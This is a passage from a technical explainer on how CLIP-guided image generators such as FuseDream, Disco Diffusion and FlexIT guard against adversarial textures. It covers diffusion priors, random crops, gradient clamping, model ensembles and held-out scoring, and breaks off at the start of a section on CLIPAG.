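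Adversarial textures may not account for all of the difference. Big Sleep's high FID indicates that its images look unlike photographs, and the older model may fail on a strange but recognisable picture that a person would match easily. FuseDream's images were more photographic, which would have helped even if they had just as much adversarial texture. Human ratings of the same images could separate the two effects.

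DM-GAN, one of several generators whose training on COCO rewarded high scores from the older model, shows the opposite pattern. The older model matched 91.9% of DM-GAN's images, a far higher share than for real photographs, while CLIP matched only 65.5%. So the older model is not stricter in general, and each model gives inflated results for systems that optimised its score.

Some of FuseDream's success with CLIP also seems specific to CLIP, since its difference is still about twice that of real photographs. Results from a variant with more adjustable numbers also suggest this. The variant raised the result with CLIP from 96.4% to 98.5%, but the result with the other model only from 65.6% to 66.1%, which is within the variation between repeated tests.

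### What else FuseDream changed

The COCO table does not isolate the effect of AugCLIP, because it has no row for FuseDream with the plain CLIP score. Nor does it compare averaging with no averaging, because Big Sleep, which Liu and colleagues describe as a "vanilla" combination of a GAN and CLIP, already averaged over 128 random crops. FuseDream used different augmentations and also changed where a run starts and which numbers the optimiser adjusts.

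FuseDream begins by drawing 10,000 random latent codes and computing the AugCLIP score of each resulting image. It keeps the best k, which are 5 in the table's main setup and 10 in the larger variant. The latent code that it then optimises is a weighted sum of these,

ξ = w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ + … + w_kξ_k,

with every weight starting at 1/k. The program adjusts both the weights and the k codes over 1,000 steps. The sum can reach the same images as a single code, but a change in one weight moves the result a long way at once, which helps the optimiser leave a poor region. For the 256-pixel version, choosing the starting codes took about 100 seconds on an Nvidia 3090 and the optimisation itself about 80.

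This first stage is itself a substantial safeguard. FuseDream chooses among 10,000 starting points, whereas Colton and colleagues chose among 20 for Big Sleep. AugCLIP can also fail if the starting point is bad. When Liu and colleagues drew the class vectors from a normal distribution instead of using those of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the finished images were still noise.

However, the special starting point does not seem strictly necessary. FuseDream also reports optimising AugCLIP without it, using BasinCMA, a slower search method that does not rely on gradients alone. After about five minutes, BasinCMA had failed to produce realistic images of a pineapple and a motorbike helmet, both of which FuseDream's own method managed. After about 30 minutes, it did produce images related to the prompts. Good starting codes may mainly save the time that a more thorough search would need.

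A high AugCLIP score also does not guarantee a coherent picture. To combine objects that BigGAN cannot easily draw together, FuseDream can generate a foreground and a background image, paste a reduced copy of the first onto the second, and optimise both for the AugCLIP score of the combined picture. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of "An elephant on top of a roof", one with a visible seam around the elephant and one in which an additional loss had blended the two parts, and the AugCLIP scores were similar. The elephant was recognisable in both versions, so the seam was not an adversarial texture, but removing it required a loss that measured something other than the match with the text.

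## CLIP-guided diffusion and Disco Diffusion: a denoiser as the prior

In 2021 Katherine Crowson, who also developed VQGAN+CLIP, published notebooks that combined CLIP with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, while CLIP's gradient steers the picture towards the prompt. The denoiser processes the picture again after each CLIP adjustment, so it can remove some of the meaningless patterns along with the noise. EleutherAI's *CLIP-Guided Diffusion* describes the method as a cheap way to make images from text because it uses two existing networks.

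Disco Diffusion is an edited version of Crowson's notebook. Its change log begins on 29 October 2021 with an update by a developer known as Somnai, and many other users contributed later. *Basic disco diffusion with masks* (htoyryla, 2022) contains a modified copy of version 5.4 with the credits and change log intact. OpenMMLab's port has nearly the same guidance code and lists the default settings.

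### How CLIP steers a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, developers mix photographs with random noise. If x₀ is a photograph and ε is noise, the mixture is

x = a · x₀ + b · ε, with a² + b² = 1.

The noise level b runs from almost 0 to almost 1, usually in 1,000 stages. The network receives x and the noise level, and learns to predict ε. Its prediction ε̂ also gives an estimate of the clean photograph:

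x̂₀ = (x − b · ε̂) / a.

Sampling, the process of making a new image, runs as follows.

1. The program fills the canvas with random noise, so b is close to 1.
2. The denoiser predicts the noise, which gives a clean estimate.
3. The program combines this estimate with slightly less noise than before. Some of that noise is what the denoiser predicted, and some may be new.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains. A run of 250 steps visits every fourth noise level.

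Early estimates of the clean image are blurry because many different photographs could have produced the same heavily noised image, and the prediction with the smallest average error is close to the average of those photographs. The layout forms before the details.

CLIP guidance changes the third step. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, write it as

μ′ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ₓ( f(x) · g(c) ).

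Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the denoiser's predicted distribution over slightly less noisy images. The vectors f(x) and g(c) are CLIP's encodings of the image and the caption, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the noisy image. The guidance scale s sets the strength of the push, and multiplying by Σ makes the push larger where the variance is higher. The formula comes from classifier guidance, an earlier method that used an image classifier's gradient instead of CLIP's.

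Crowson's notebook used either OpenAI's denoiser for images 256 pixels wide or a 512-pixel model that Crowson had trained for a further 8,100 steps so that it no longer needed a category label. Both were trained on ImageNet and neither took text as input, so the prompt influenced the picture only through CLIP's gradient.

### Why the denoiser acts as a prior

The denoiser learned to separate photographs from noise. If CLIP's gradient adds a faint pattern that never occurs in photographs, the denoiser will tend to remove it as noise at the next step. An eye or the edge of a roof is more likely to survive, because the photographs it was trained on contain such things.

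VQGAN limits adversarial textures within single patches but doesn't constrain how the patches are arranged. A denoiser at a high noise level must estimate the layout of the whole picture, so it can correct large shapes early and textures later. The program also passes through each noise level only once, whereas direct optimisation can keep raising the score of the same picture for hundreds of steps.

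Research on adversarial attacks gives some idea of what a denoiser can remove. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) took photographs that had been altered to fool a classifier, added a small amount of noise and removed it with a diffusion model. They tested this against attackers who could compute gradients through the whole defence. On attacked ImageNet photographs, accuracy was up to 7.68 percentage points higher than for the best previous classifiers trained on adversarial examples.

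Nie and colleagues also prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. Noise has this effect on any two sets of images, including cats and dogs, so there must be enough to remove the attack but not so much that the subject is lost too.

Later work shows that the protection is far from complete. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that a low level of noise is too little for an effective defence, and applies more noise to the pixels that most influence the classifier. *NADD* (2026) uses much stronger noise throughout and reports a record 44.23% accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs.

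CLIP-guided diffusion has a harder task than these defences in one respect, because it applies CLIP's gradient again after every step. The denoiser has 200 more steps to remove a pattern added at step 50 of 250, but only five to remove one added at step 245. By then the noise level is low, so the denoiser makes only small changes. Adversarial textures should therefore be most likely in fine detail that forms near the end.

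The denoiser also does not strictly limit what the picture can contain. Nichol and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a dataset with images of people filtered out, then used it in Crowson's program with the public CLIP model. The combination could still produce face-like objects, some with recognisable expressions. CLIP's gradient can evidently push a denoiser towards things that were rare or absent in its training data, which could include adversarial textures.

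Usually, though, the training photographs strongly influenced the results. Mullis warns in *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a packaged version of Crowson's program, that results lean heavily towards ImageNet. Prompts for concrete, photographic subjects worked better than abstract ones, and ImageNet's own categories worked especially well.

### Noisy images and two ways to score them

CLIP learned from ordinary images, but for most of a diffusion run the picture is covered in noise. CLIP's gradient on such a picture may have little to do with the subject under the noise.

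Crowson's solution was to let CLIP score the denoiser's clean estimate. In Disco Diffusion, CLIP receives a blend of this estimate and the noisy picture:

b · x̂₀ + (1 − b) · x.

At high noise levels the blend is almost entirely the clean estimate. Near the end it is mostly the picture, which has little noise left. If the estimate contains no noise, the noise in the blend has strength b(1 − b), which is at most 0.25.

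| Noise level b of the picture | Share of the clean estimate in the blend | Noise left in the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 |

The program has to turn CLIP's gradient for the blend into a gradient for the noisy picture by backpropagating through the denoiser. With a large denoiser, this takes a lot of time and memory. Crowson therefore trained a much smaller "secondary model" to provide the clean estimates, and Disco Diffusion adopted it on 22 November 2021. The large model still does the denoising. Users reported faster runs with the smaller model, possibly with some loss of detail.

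The secondary model predicts a different quantity, v = a · ε − b · x₀, from which the clean estimate is a · x − b · v. The usual formula divides by a, which is small at high noise levels. At b = 0.995, a is only about 0.1, so any error in the predicted noise becomes about ten times larger. Predicting v avoids this division, so the error does not grow.

Backpropagating through the denoiser also filters CLIP's gradient. If the denoiser removes a change to the noisy picture as noise, that change does not affect the clean estimate, so CLIP's gradient cannot favour it through the denoiser. The filter weakens towards the end of the run, because the noisy picture's share of the blend bypasses the denoiser and grows as the noise level falls. At a noise level of 0.1, that share is 90%.

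Estimates of the clean image remove the noise, but at early steps they are blurry, and blurry images were also rare in CLIP's training data. The other solution is to train CLIP on noisy images. Nichol and colleagues did this by giving the image encoder both a noised image and its noise level, while otherwise keeping CLIP's original objective. They trained these "noised CLIP" models on 64 × 64 pixel images for 390,000 steps, with about 32,000 image-text pairs per step. This took far more compute than training a small denoiser, but it removed the need to estimate the clean image.

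The team compared the two solutions by using a noised CLIP to guide an ImageNet diffusion model and judging its images against those from Crowson's notebook. Their version used no augmentations or extra losses, yet they rated its images equal or better. They suggest that earlier programs needed augmentations largely because CLIP had not learned to recognise noisy or blurry images.

That can only be part of the explanation, since CLIPDraw produced nonsense without augmentation even though its drawings contained no noise. The comparison is also uneven and consists of example pictures. The notebook worked directly at 256 pixels, while the noised CLIP guided a 64-pixel model whose output the team then enlarged with its own second model. That second model was trained on captioned images and may have improved the results.

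Training on noise might also have made CLIP's gradient more meaningful in general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found that classifiers trained on noisy images give gradients that produce recognisable objects, even with a single noisy copy per step. Noised CLIP was trained similarly, and each diffusion step supplies one noisy copy. If so, noised CLIP changes the scorer in a way that reduces adversarial textures, as well as making it work on noisy inputs.

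### Disco Diffusion's views

On 24 December 2021, Disco Diffusion adopted a new cropping method from a contributor called Dango233. It uses overviews, which show the whole picture, and inner crops, which show random squares from it. The balance between the two changes during the run.

| Views per batch | Noisiest 400 of the 1,000 levels | Remaining 600 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews | 12 | 4 |
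| Inner crops | 4 | 12 |
| Views made grey on purpose | 1 | 3 |

At each step, the program processes four batches of 16 views, so each CLIP model scores 64 views. It computes the gradient for one batch at a time and averages the four results, which takes more time but needs only enough memory for 16 views.

Disco Diffusion uses many overviews and few inner crops early in the run, while the layout is forming, and adds more inner crops once the main shapes are in place and CLIP has to guide the detail. The early overviews should discourage the repeated subjects that close-up crops encourage. Users found that too many inner crops, or very small ones, could break a picture into a mosaic.

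CLIP needs a square input, so to make an overview of a wide picture, the program adds black bars before shrinking it. At 1280 × 768 pixels, the bars cover 40% of the overview. An inner crop of the same picture is between 224 and 768 pixels wide, and 496 on average with the default settings.

Grey views prevent the optimiser from raising the score through colour alone. OpenMMLab's documentation says that they may give clearer shapes and edges, especially early in the run. The settings accordingly call for 20% of inner crops to be grey at first and none later, but the code makes one grey in every batch, whatever the setting, because a comparison includes zero. It also makes two overviews grey when there are exactly four, as in the later phase, but none when there are 12. Each late batch therefore has three grey views, compared with one in each early batch.

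After cropping, the program applies random changes to the views:

- a mirror image half the time;
- a rotation of up to 10 degrees and a shift of up to 5%;
- a conversion to grey 10% of the time;
- small changes in colour;
- weak noise, added three times.

These changes produce less variety than the number of views suggests. The program applies them to a whole batch at once, so the image library gives every view in the batch the same rotation, shift and colour change, and only the noise differs. In the early phase, the 12 overviews in a batch are therefore almost identical, and the 48 overviews in a step amount to four distinct ones. Repeating an overview gives the whole picture more weight in the average but does little to expose patterns that depend on one framing. Much of the variety has to come from new random draws at later steps.

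The older crop class, which remains in the code, altered each crop separately and more strongly, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and frequent changes of perspective. Its crop sizes still have Big Sleep's mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 0.3, but it first adds a black border around the picture. htoyryla's copy uses this class only to encode pictures that a user supplies instead of a text prompt.

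### The gradient clamp

Disco Diffusion limits the size of the gradient before it reaches the sampler. If the gradient's root mean square over all pixels and colour channels exceeds 0.05, the program scales the whole gradient down until the root mean square is 0.05, without changing the gradient's direction.

In the default sampler, a gradient g reduces the predicted noise by b · g, which moves the clean estimate by

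b² · g / a.

Pixel values run from −1 to 1. When the gradient is at its limit of 0.05, a typical pixel in the clean estimate moves by 0.50 at a noise level of 0.995, by 0.034 at 0.7 and by 0.005 at 0.3. CLIP can therefore change the layout greatly at the start, but near the end one step moves a typical pixel by less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

The clamp prevents sudden jumps that the denoiser could not correct. Adversarial patterns can still form, because small changes add up over many steps and attackers can fool CLIP by changing each pixel by only four brightness levels.

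Once the gradient reaches the limit, a higher guidance scale has little effect. Doubling the default scale of 5,000 doubles the gradient, and the clamp then halves it. This may be why Disco Diffusion could use a scale of 5,000 when earlier versions of the method used about 1,000.

*CLIP Guided Diffusion, version 2*, a later program by Crowson (crowsonkb on GitHub), uses a limit of 0.05 differently. If guidance would change a step by more than that, the program takes a smaller step instead of shrinking the gradient. CLIP keeps its influence, but the denoiser processes the picture more often. According to the documentation, the limit shortens steps mainly at high noise levels, where guidance has the largest effect, and a lower limit gives better images. Strong guidance therefore makes the program slower, and the default settings require at least 97 steps even if the limit never shortens one.

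### Three penalties that do little by default

The guidance code also has penalties for three kinds of fault.

- The range penalty is meant to stop colours from going beyond what a screen can show. It squares the amount by which each value in the clean estimate exceeds the interval from −1 to 1. A value of 1.2 contributes 0.04, and values inside the interval contribute nothing.
- The saturation penalty is meant to prevent the same fault in the blend that CLIP receives. It uses the excess itself, so a value of 1.2 contributes 0.2.
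- The roughness penalty squares the differences between neighbouring pixels to suppress fine noise, like the smoothness penalties in feature visualisation.

With the default settings, none of these penalties affects the picture. The saturation and roughness penalties have a weight of 0. The range penalty has a weight of 150, but its gradient is zero because the program computes gradients with respect to the blend, and the range penalty depends only on the clean estimate. The blend is made from that estimate, but the estimate doesn't depend on the blend.

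Users nevertheless reported that a lower range weight gave stronger contrast and more vivid colours. An earlier version of the code may have behaved differently, or users may have mistaken ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the setting. Either possibility is a reason to treat their other reports with caution.

The roughness penalty had a weight of 150 in early versions. Developers could apparently turn it off without the pictures turning into noise, which suggests that the denoiser, the views and the clamp were enough protection without it. Nobody seems to have tested these three separately.

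### When guidance was too strong

Users' observations about guidance strength in 2022 came from experience rather than controlled tests. A higher guidance scale generally helped up to a point, after which the picture became distorted, with extremely saturated colours or whole areas of solid white or black. Skipping the first few steps, where the changes are largest, sometimes prevented this. Users also recommended turning the clamp off as a test. If the picture changed drastically, the guidance scale was probably too high.

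Mullis also describes the method as somewhat unstable and advises adjusting the guidance scale and penalties for some prompts. Larger pictures needed a higher scale. Crowson's later program raises it automatically, giving a picture of 1024 × 768 pixels three times the scale of a 512 × 512 one.

Solid white areas resemble Big Sleep's collapses more than adversarial textures, and the cause is probably similar. CLIP likely pushed the picture outside the range that the denoiser had learned to handle. Strong guidance can therefore fail either by pushing the picture out of that range or by adding patterns that CLIP scores highly and the denoiser leaves in place. Users mostly describe the first problem.

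### GLIDE's comparison with guidance that does not use CLIP

Nichol and colleagues provide better evidence on the second kind of failure. They trained a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model on captioned images, so their denoiser took the prompt as input. They compared two ways of making it follow the prompt more closely, guidance from a noised CLIP and classifier-free guidance.

Classifier-free guidance needs no separate scorer. The team replaced 20% of the captions with empty text in a final stage of training, so the denoiser also learned to work without a prompt. At each sampling step, it predicts the noise once with the caption c and once with empty text ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference:

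ε′ = ε̂(x | ∅) + s · ( ε̂(x | c) − ε̂(x | ∅) ).

Setting s = 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the caption, and setting s = 3 gives a result three times as far from the prediction without a caption.

The team first compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on 64 × 64 pixel images generated for 30,000 MS COCO captions. As they increased the strength of both, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more for a given FID, but classifier-free guidance did as well or better on other measures of quality and variety. The team suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" instead of matching the captions better.

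To test this, they first used human judgements to choose the best strength for each method. They then showed people pairs of images at 256 × 256 pixels and asked either which looked more like a photograph or which fitted the caption better, collecting 1,000 comparisons for each question. The table gives the results as Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning.

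| Guidance | Looks like a photograph | Fits the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| Noised CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

These scores mean that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance in about 71% of comparisons for realism and 62% for caption match. They would prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance in about 69% of comparisons for caption match, but only 52% for realism. CLIP guidance therefore did make images fit their captions better, though by less than the CLIP score implied.

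The scoring model was OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, and the guiding model was a larger CLIP that the team had trained on noisy images and partly different data. If some of the gain was false, it carried over from one CLIP model to the other, so a second CLIP model would be an imperfect held-out scorer even when its size and training differ.

The human ratings support the team's suspicion but don't prove it. People compared each method at one strength, while the CLIP scores covered many strengths and smaller images. A low rating could also come from faults unrelated to adversarial patterns, such as poor lighting or a misshapen hand. The team did not test for adversarial patterns directly, for instance by checking whether the score dropped after a slight shift or blur.

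The test is also weak evidence about how Crowson's notebooks compare with other methods, because its denoiser received the prompt in every condition. In the notebooks, CLIP was the only source of information about the prompt, so users needed it to make the image match the text.

### What replaced CLIP guidance

Diffusion models trained on captioned images removed that need. Mullis's page now recommends versions of GLIDE as much faster and more reliable. Crowson moved in the same direction with *V-Diffusion*, which includes a model that uses classifier-free guidance.

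*Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) traces image editing from methods such as DiffusionCLIP, which steered a diffusion model with CLIP, to text-to-image models with extra inputs that control the result, including edge maps and object outlines.

Disco Diffusion is no longer being developed. In November 2026, Enterprise DNA, which tracks software projects, listed version 5.4 from June 2022 as the latest release and counted 1,223 days since the last change to the code. An online demo, *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, still runs the 2021 method, with the stated aim of keeping it alive.

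CLIP remained in use for image generation, but in a different role. The code in *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* shows that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors for the denoiser. It does not use CLIP's image encoder to steer the picture, so it has no CLIP score that a meaningless pattern could raise.

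## Averaging several CLIP models: Disco Diffusion's model menu and FlexIT

Random views cannot remove a pattern that raises one CLIP model's score in every view. Adding a second model may remove it, because that model may not share the quirk that the pattern exploits. Disco Diffusion let users select several CLIP models for this purpose. The best measurements of the effect come from FlexIT, an image editor published in 2022.

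### How far a high score carries over

Averaging over models helps only if changes that falsely raise one model's score mostly fail to raise another's. When Lao Beyer and colleagues optimised free pixels, the CLIP score rose sharply while the SigLIP score hardly moved, which fits this assumption. But Zhao and colleagues made barely visible changes that also misled models they had not optimised against, so some patterns do transfer.

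Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues systematically compared three models in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021). Their program, Dream Fields, optimises a 3D object instead of a picture. A small neural network stores the density and colour of every point in space, and at each step the program renders the object from a random direction and scores the result against a caption. They made two objects for each of 153 captions, rendered them from a camera height not used in the optimisation, and used each model to select the matching caption. The table shows how often each model's selection was correct.

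| Objects optimised with | Judged by CLIP B/32 | Judged by CLIP B/16 | Judged by LiT B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 86.6% (same model) | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8% | 93.5% (same model) | 35.6% |
| LiT B/32 | 59.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% (same model) |
| None (real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |

Each model matched objects made with it more often than real photographs, and every other model matched those objects less often. A large part of each score was therefore specific to one model. Khalid, Xie and colleagues (2022) found the same in *CLIP-Mesh*, which deforms a mesh. Objects optimised with B/16 passed 96.7% of the time under B/16 and 67.8% under B/32.

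The two CLIP models were trained on the same 400 million pairs, and LiT was trained by the same method on 3.6 billion different pairs. Objects made with one CLIP model scored much higher under the other than under LiT, which would be expected if models trained on the same data share weaknesses. LiT may also be worse at recognising small synthetic renders, although it did nearly as well as CLIP on photographs. Jain and colleagues thought the LiT objects had the most detailed shapes and textures, yet these objects scored no higher under B/32 than those made with B/16. They suggest that the shared training data may have favoured the B/16 objects.

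CLIP models probably also share a sensitivity to written words, though this weakness may be stronger in some than in others. Khalid and colleagues' program wrote "Everest" on its model of the mountain when guided by B/16, and they report that using B/32 reduced the problem.

### How Disco Diffusion combines its models

According to the notebook's credits, preserved in htoyryla's copy, a developer called Vark added code to load several CLIP models at once, which "may greatly improve accuracy". The credits include no date for the change and no test of the claim. The change log has no entry for it, so the feature may already have been in the notebook that Somnai edited in October 2021.

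Disco Diffusion 5.4 offers nine CLIP models from OpenAI, of which four are vision transformers and five are convolutional networks. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and RN50 are switched on by default. The developers added the CLIP-like SLIP models in December 2021 but removed them the following April.

OpenMMLab's port shows how the models work together at each step:

1. For each model, the program draws separate overviews and inner crops and resizes them to that model's input size. This size is also the smallest inner crop, so a model with a 336-pixel input never receives the 224-pixel close-ups that ViT-B/32 can receive.
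2. It computes that model's average loss over the views and the gradient with respect to the picture.
3. It adds the gradients from all the models, without dividing by their number.
4. It passes the sum back to the noisy picture and applies the gradient clamp.

When the models' losses are added, an adversarial pattern can still lower the total by raising one model's score enough, even if the other scores fall. For example, if three models each give a picture a cosine of 0.3, their losses are 0.80 each, or 2.40 in total. A picture with cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a lower total loss, about 2.31, even though two of its three scores are worse. Raising the lowest of the three scores would prevent this, but Disco Diffusion does not do this.

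The missing division also makes the effect of an extra model hard to measure. If K models give gradients of equal length ℓ, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of c, the length of their sum is

ℓ · √(K + K(K − 1)c).

With three models, this is 1.73ℓ if the gradients are unrelated and 3ℓ if they are identical. Adding models therefore also strengthens guidance, as a higher guidance scale would. If the clamp is already limiting the gradient, however, the total push stays the same and only its direction changes.

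Each model also scores its own 64 views, so three models score 192 per step. If three models produce a better picture, the improvement could come from the variety of networks, the stronger guidance or the extra views.

### KaliYuga's charts

The artist KaliYuga compared combinations of these models in *Model Comparison Study for Disco Diffusion v. 5*. Version 5 dates from early 2022. The first chart plots every combination of what KaliYuga calls primary models against every combination of secondary models, and the second swaps the axes. The rest cover each model separately. All the images used the DDIM sampler. KaliYuga left out RN50x64 because it would not run on Colab Pro, Google's paid notebook service. KaliYuga draws no conclusion about which combination is best.

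A chart with one image per combination can reveal a large, consistent effect. If every image in a row shares a look that the other rows lack, the model used throughout that row is a plausible cause, because the row contains several runs. Artists can also use the chart to choose a look they like, which may be all they need.

The chart cannot show that one cell is better than its neighbour, since another random seed might reverse the order. Fixing the seed does not solve this in Disco Diffusion, because the models draw their crops from one sequence of random numbers, so adding a model changes the crops the others receive from then on. The combinations also still differ in guidance strength. A more convincing comparison would use several seeds and prompts per combination, keep the gradient at a fixed length, and have people or a held-out scorer judge the results.

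### FlexIT's design

Couairon, Grechka and colleagues (2022), in *FlexIT*, ran a comparison much closer to this. Their program edits a photograph according to a request such as "cat → tiger", while trying to leave the rest unchanged. It encodes the photograph as a VQGAN grid, then optimises the grid for 160 steps towards a target vector

P = C(T) + 0.2 · C(I₀) − 0.4 · C(S).

Here C is CLIP's encoding, T is the new subject, S is the old one, and I₀ is the original photograph. The loss is the squared distance between the edited image's vector and P, plus two penalties. One keeps the image close to the original, using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on another network's features. The other limits changes to the grid.

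By default, FlexIT uses three CLIP networks, ViT-B/32, RN50 and RN50x4. For each one, it averages the vectors of eight randomly flipped, rotated and cropped views, then joins the three averages end to end. If a and b are the vectors from two networks and p and q their targets, then

‖(a, b) − (p, q)‖² = ‖a − p‖² + ‖b − q‖².

Joining the vectors therefore amounts to adding the losses, much as Disco Diffusion does. But FlexIT scales the gradient to a fixed length before each update, so adding networks does not increase the step size.

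FlexIT evaluates its edits with DeiT, an image classifier not used in the optimisation. An edit succeeds if DeiT ranks the new subject first among 273 classes. DeiT was trained on ImageNet's labels rather than captions, so it is less likely than another CLIP model to share CLIP's weaknesses. In the main test, 51.3% of FlexIT's edits succeeded, compared with 1.6% for photographs passed through VQGAN without editing and 90.6% for real photographs of the new subject.

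### More networks or more views

The supplement to *FlexIT* (2022) reports the success rate for different numbers of networks and views. "None" means that each network received the unaltered image.

| CLIP networks | None | 1 view each | 8 views each | 32 views each | Seconds per image (1 / 32 views) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 9.4% | 37.5% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 27 / 53 |
| RN50x4 | 13.4% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 35 / 122 |
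| Both of these | 23.0% | 50.6% | 47.8% | 47.4% | 39 / 160 |
| Three (adding RN50) | 30.4% | 54.9% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 45 / 190 |
| Five (adding ViT-B/16 and RN50x16) | 39.6% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 52.0% | 70 / 560 |

Compared with ViT-B/32 alone and no augmentation, a single augmented view raises the success rate by about 28 percentage points, five networks without augmentation raise it by about 30, and the two together raise it by 51. Each safeguard therefore seems to remove many false gains that the other leaves.

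The number of views matters much less than the number of networks. Two networks with one view each succeed more often than either network alone with 32 views, so extra views can't be the main reason for the improvement. One new view per step is enough here, probably because the program draws 160 of them during a run. Using more views per step slightly lowers the success rate but keeps the image closer to the original.

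Adding networks may also increase the CLIP part of the loss, which would make the fixed penalties relatively weaker and let the program change the photograph more. The other measurements make this an unlikely explanation. When Couairon and colleagues cut the LPIPS penalty to a third, success rose from 52.6% to 66.2%, but the images moved further from the originals and the CSFID, which compares edited images with real photographs of the new subject, did not improve. Going from ViT-B/32 to five networks, with one view each, improved the CSFID from 76.5 to 51.9 while the images stayed slightly closer to the originals.

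It is less clear which property of the added networks helps. Couairon and colleagues describe transformers and convolutional networks as complementary, but they did not test a pair of the same type. They also added the networks in a fixed order that ended with the largest, RN50x16, and did not run it alone, so some of the last gain could come from RN50x16 being better than the other networks.

Using several CLIP networks did not remove the need for a generator prior. When the FlexIT team optimised pixels directly, the method added fine-grained artefacts and barely changed the subject. The paper compares this result to adversarial examples. The penalty for departing from the original image may have contributed, because it discourages drawing a new subject.

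Using several CLIP networks also did not stop FlexIT from writing words in the image. When asked to turn a French horn into a sax, it wrote "sax" in the image. When asked for a papillon, a breed of dog, it put a butterfly on the dog's head, because *papillon* is French for butterfly. Networks trained on the same captions can share such associations, so an image that exploits them can still score well when the networks are combined.

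*Diffusion-based Image Translation using Disentangled Style and Content Representation* (2022), which presents a competing method, finds that FlexIT preserves the layout of the original but does not properly change the subject. This is plausible, since about half of FlexIT's own test edits failed.

### Judging with a model left out

The same reasoning supports scoring the finished image with a held-out model. A model used in the average can't provide that independent score, because it helped make the image. Couairon and colleagues could use all five CLIP networks then available to them because they had a classifier to evaluate the results.

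Jain and colleagues optimised with CLIP B/16, added their safeguards one at a time, and tested each addition with held-out scorers.

| Version of Dream Fields | Right caption, CLIP B/32 | Right caption, LiT B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before crops | 24.2% | 10.5% |
| With random crops | 25.8% | 10.5% |
| With a penalty on opacity | 23.7% | 7.6% |
| With random backgrounds | 44.1% | 26.1% |

Random crops made no clear difference, perhaps because the changing camera direction already varied the views. Random backgrounds place noise, checkerboards or other textures behind the object at each step, so the optimiser cannot rely on filling the scene with faint material. They had a large effect under both evaluators. The opacity penalty was already in place and probably contributed, since without it the optimiser filled the scene with opaque material that hid the backgrounds.

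Khalid and colleagues' tests show how the score of the optimised model compares with those of held-out ones.

| Version of CLIP-Mesh, each adding to the last | B/16 (optimised) | B/32 | L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random backgrounds or positions | 77.7% | 47.7% | 53.5% |
| Random backgrounds | 81.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% |
| Random positions | 90.1% | 60.5% | 73.2% |
| Larger renders | 92.1% | 62.7% | 70.5% |
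| Prior loss | 91.5% | 77.7% | 74.5% |

Shifting the object away from the centre raised both held-out scores by more than it raised the optimised one, so the gain did not come only from fooling B/16 better. The effect of larger renders is less certain, because the two held-out models gave conflicting results and a difference of 2.7 points is only about four of the 153 objects.

The prior loss compares each render with a typical image vector predicted from the caption. Khalid and colleagues had trained that predictor only on vectors from B/32, so the run in the last row presumably used B/32 as a second model in the optimisation. If so, B/32's 15-point gain is not independent evidence. L/14, which was still held out, rose by 4 points.

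*Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models* (2022) reports that combining several image augmentations produces coherent 3D objects and helps prevent adversarial examples. *Alpha-CLIP* (2023), also working with 3D objects, repeats the held-out test using B/16 for optimisation and B/32 for evaluation. The original versions of both models were trained on the same data.

Even a held-out model can miss serious faults. *DreamFusion* (2022), which uses a diffusion model to guide 3D objects, also scored objects with their surface colours removed. Without the colours, its own version of Dream Fields did little better than chance, while DreamFusion's objects matched their captions 58.5% of the time. Most of the Dream Fields score had evidently come from the colours. In another DreamFusion test, the version that scored highest on coloured renders produced a dog with several heads.

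### Memory and time

The Disco Diffusion notebook advises that more models are typically better but have a "hefty VRAM cost", meaning they use a lot of the graphics card's memory. The weights of every selected model must stay loaded, although the program processes only one batch of views at a time. Each additional model also increases computing time.

In FlexIT's tests, using more networks was more efficient than using more views. Five networks with one view each took less time per image than RN50x4 alone with 32 views, and succeeded more than twice as often.

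Crowson and colleagues, who left ensembles out of VQGAN+CLIP to save memory, acknowledge that an ensemble can produce better images.

*Majesty Diffusion*, a later notebook by Dango233 and apolinario, instead offered a wider range of models. It used a library by dmarx to load CLIP-like models such as CLOOB, and added an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. To save memory, the notebook can use gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. The OpenCLIP model was trained on different data from OpenAI's CLIP, but the data wasn't completely independent, because LAION had used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which image-text pairs to keep.

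## CLIPAG: retraining CLIP so that its gradients look meaningful

Most of the safeguards so far leave CLIP unchanged and restrict the picture, vary the views or add more models. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) instead retrains CLIP's image encoder so that its gradient no longer favours meaningless patterns. It uses adversarial training, a method developed to protect image classifiers from attack.

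### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on real images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each image that a small change can produce. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, write the quantity to minimise as

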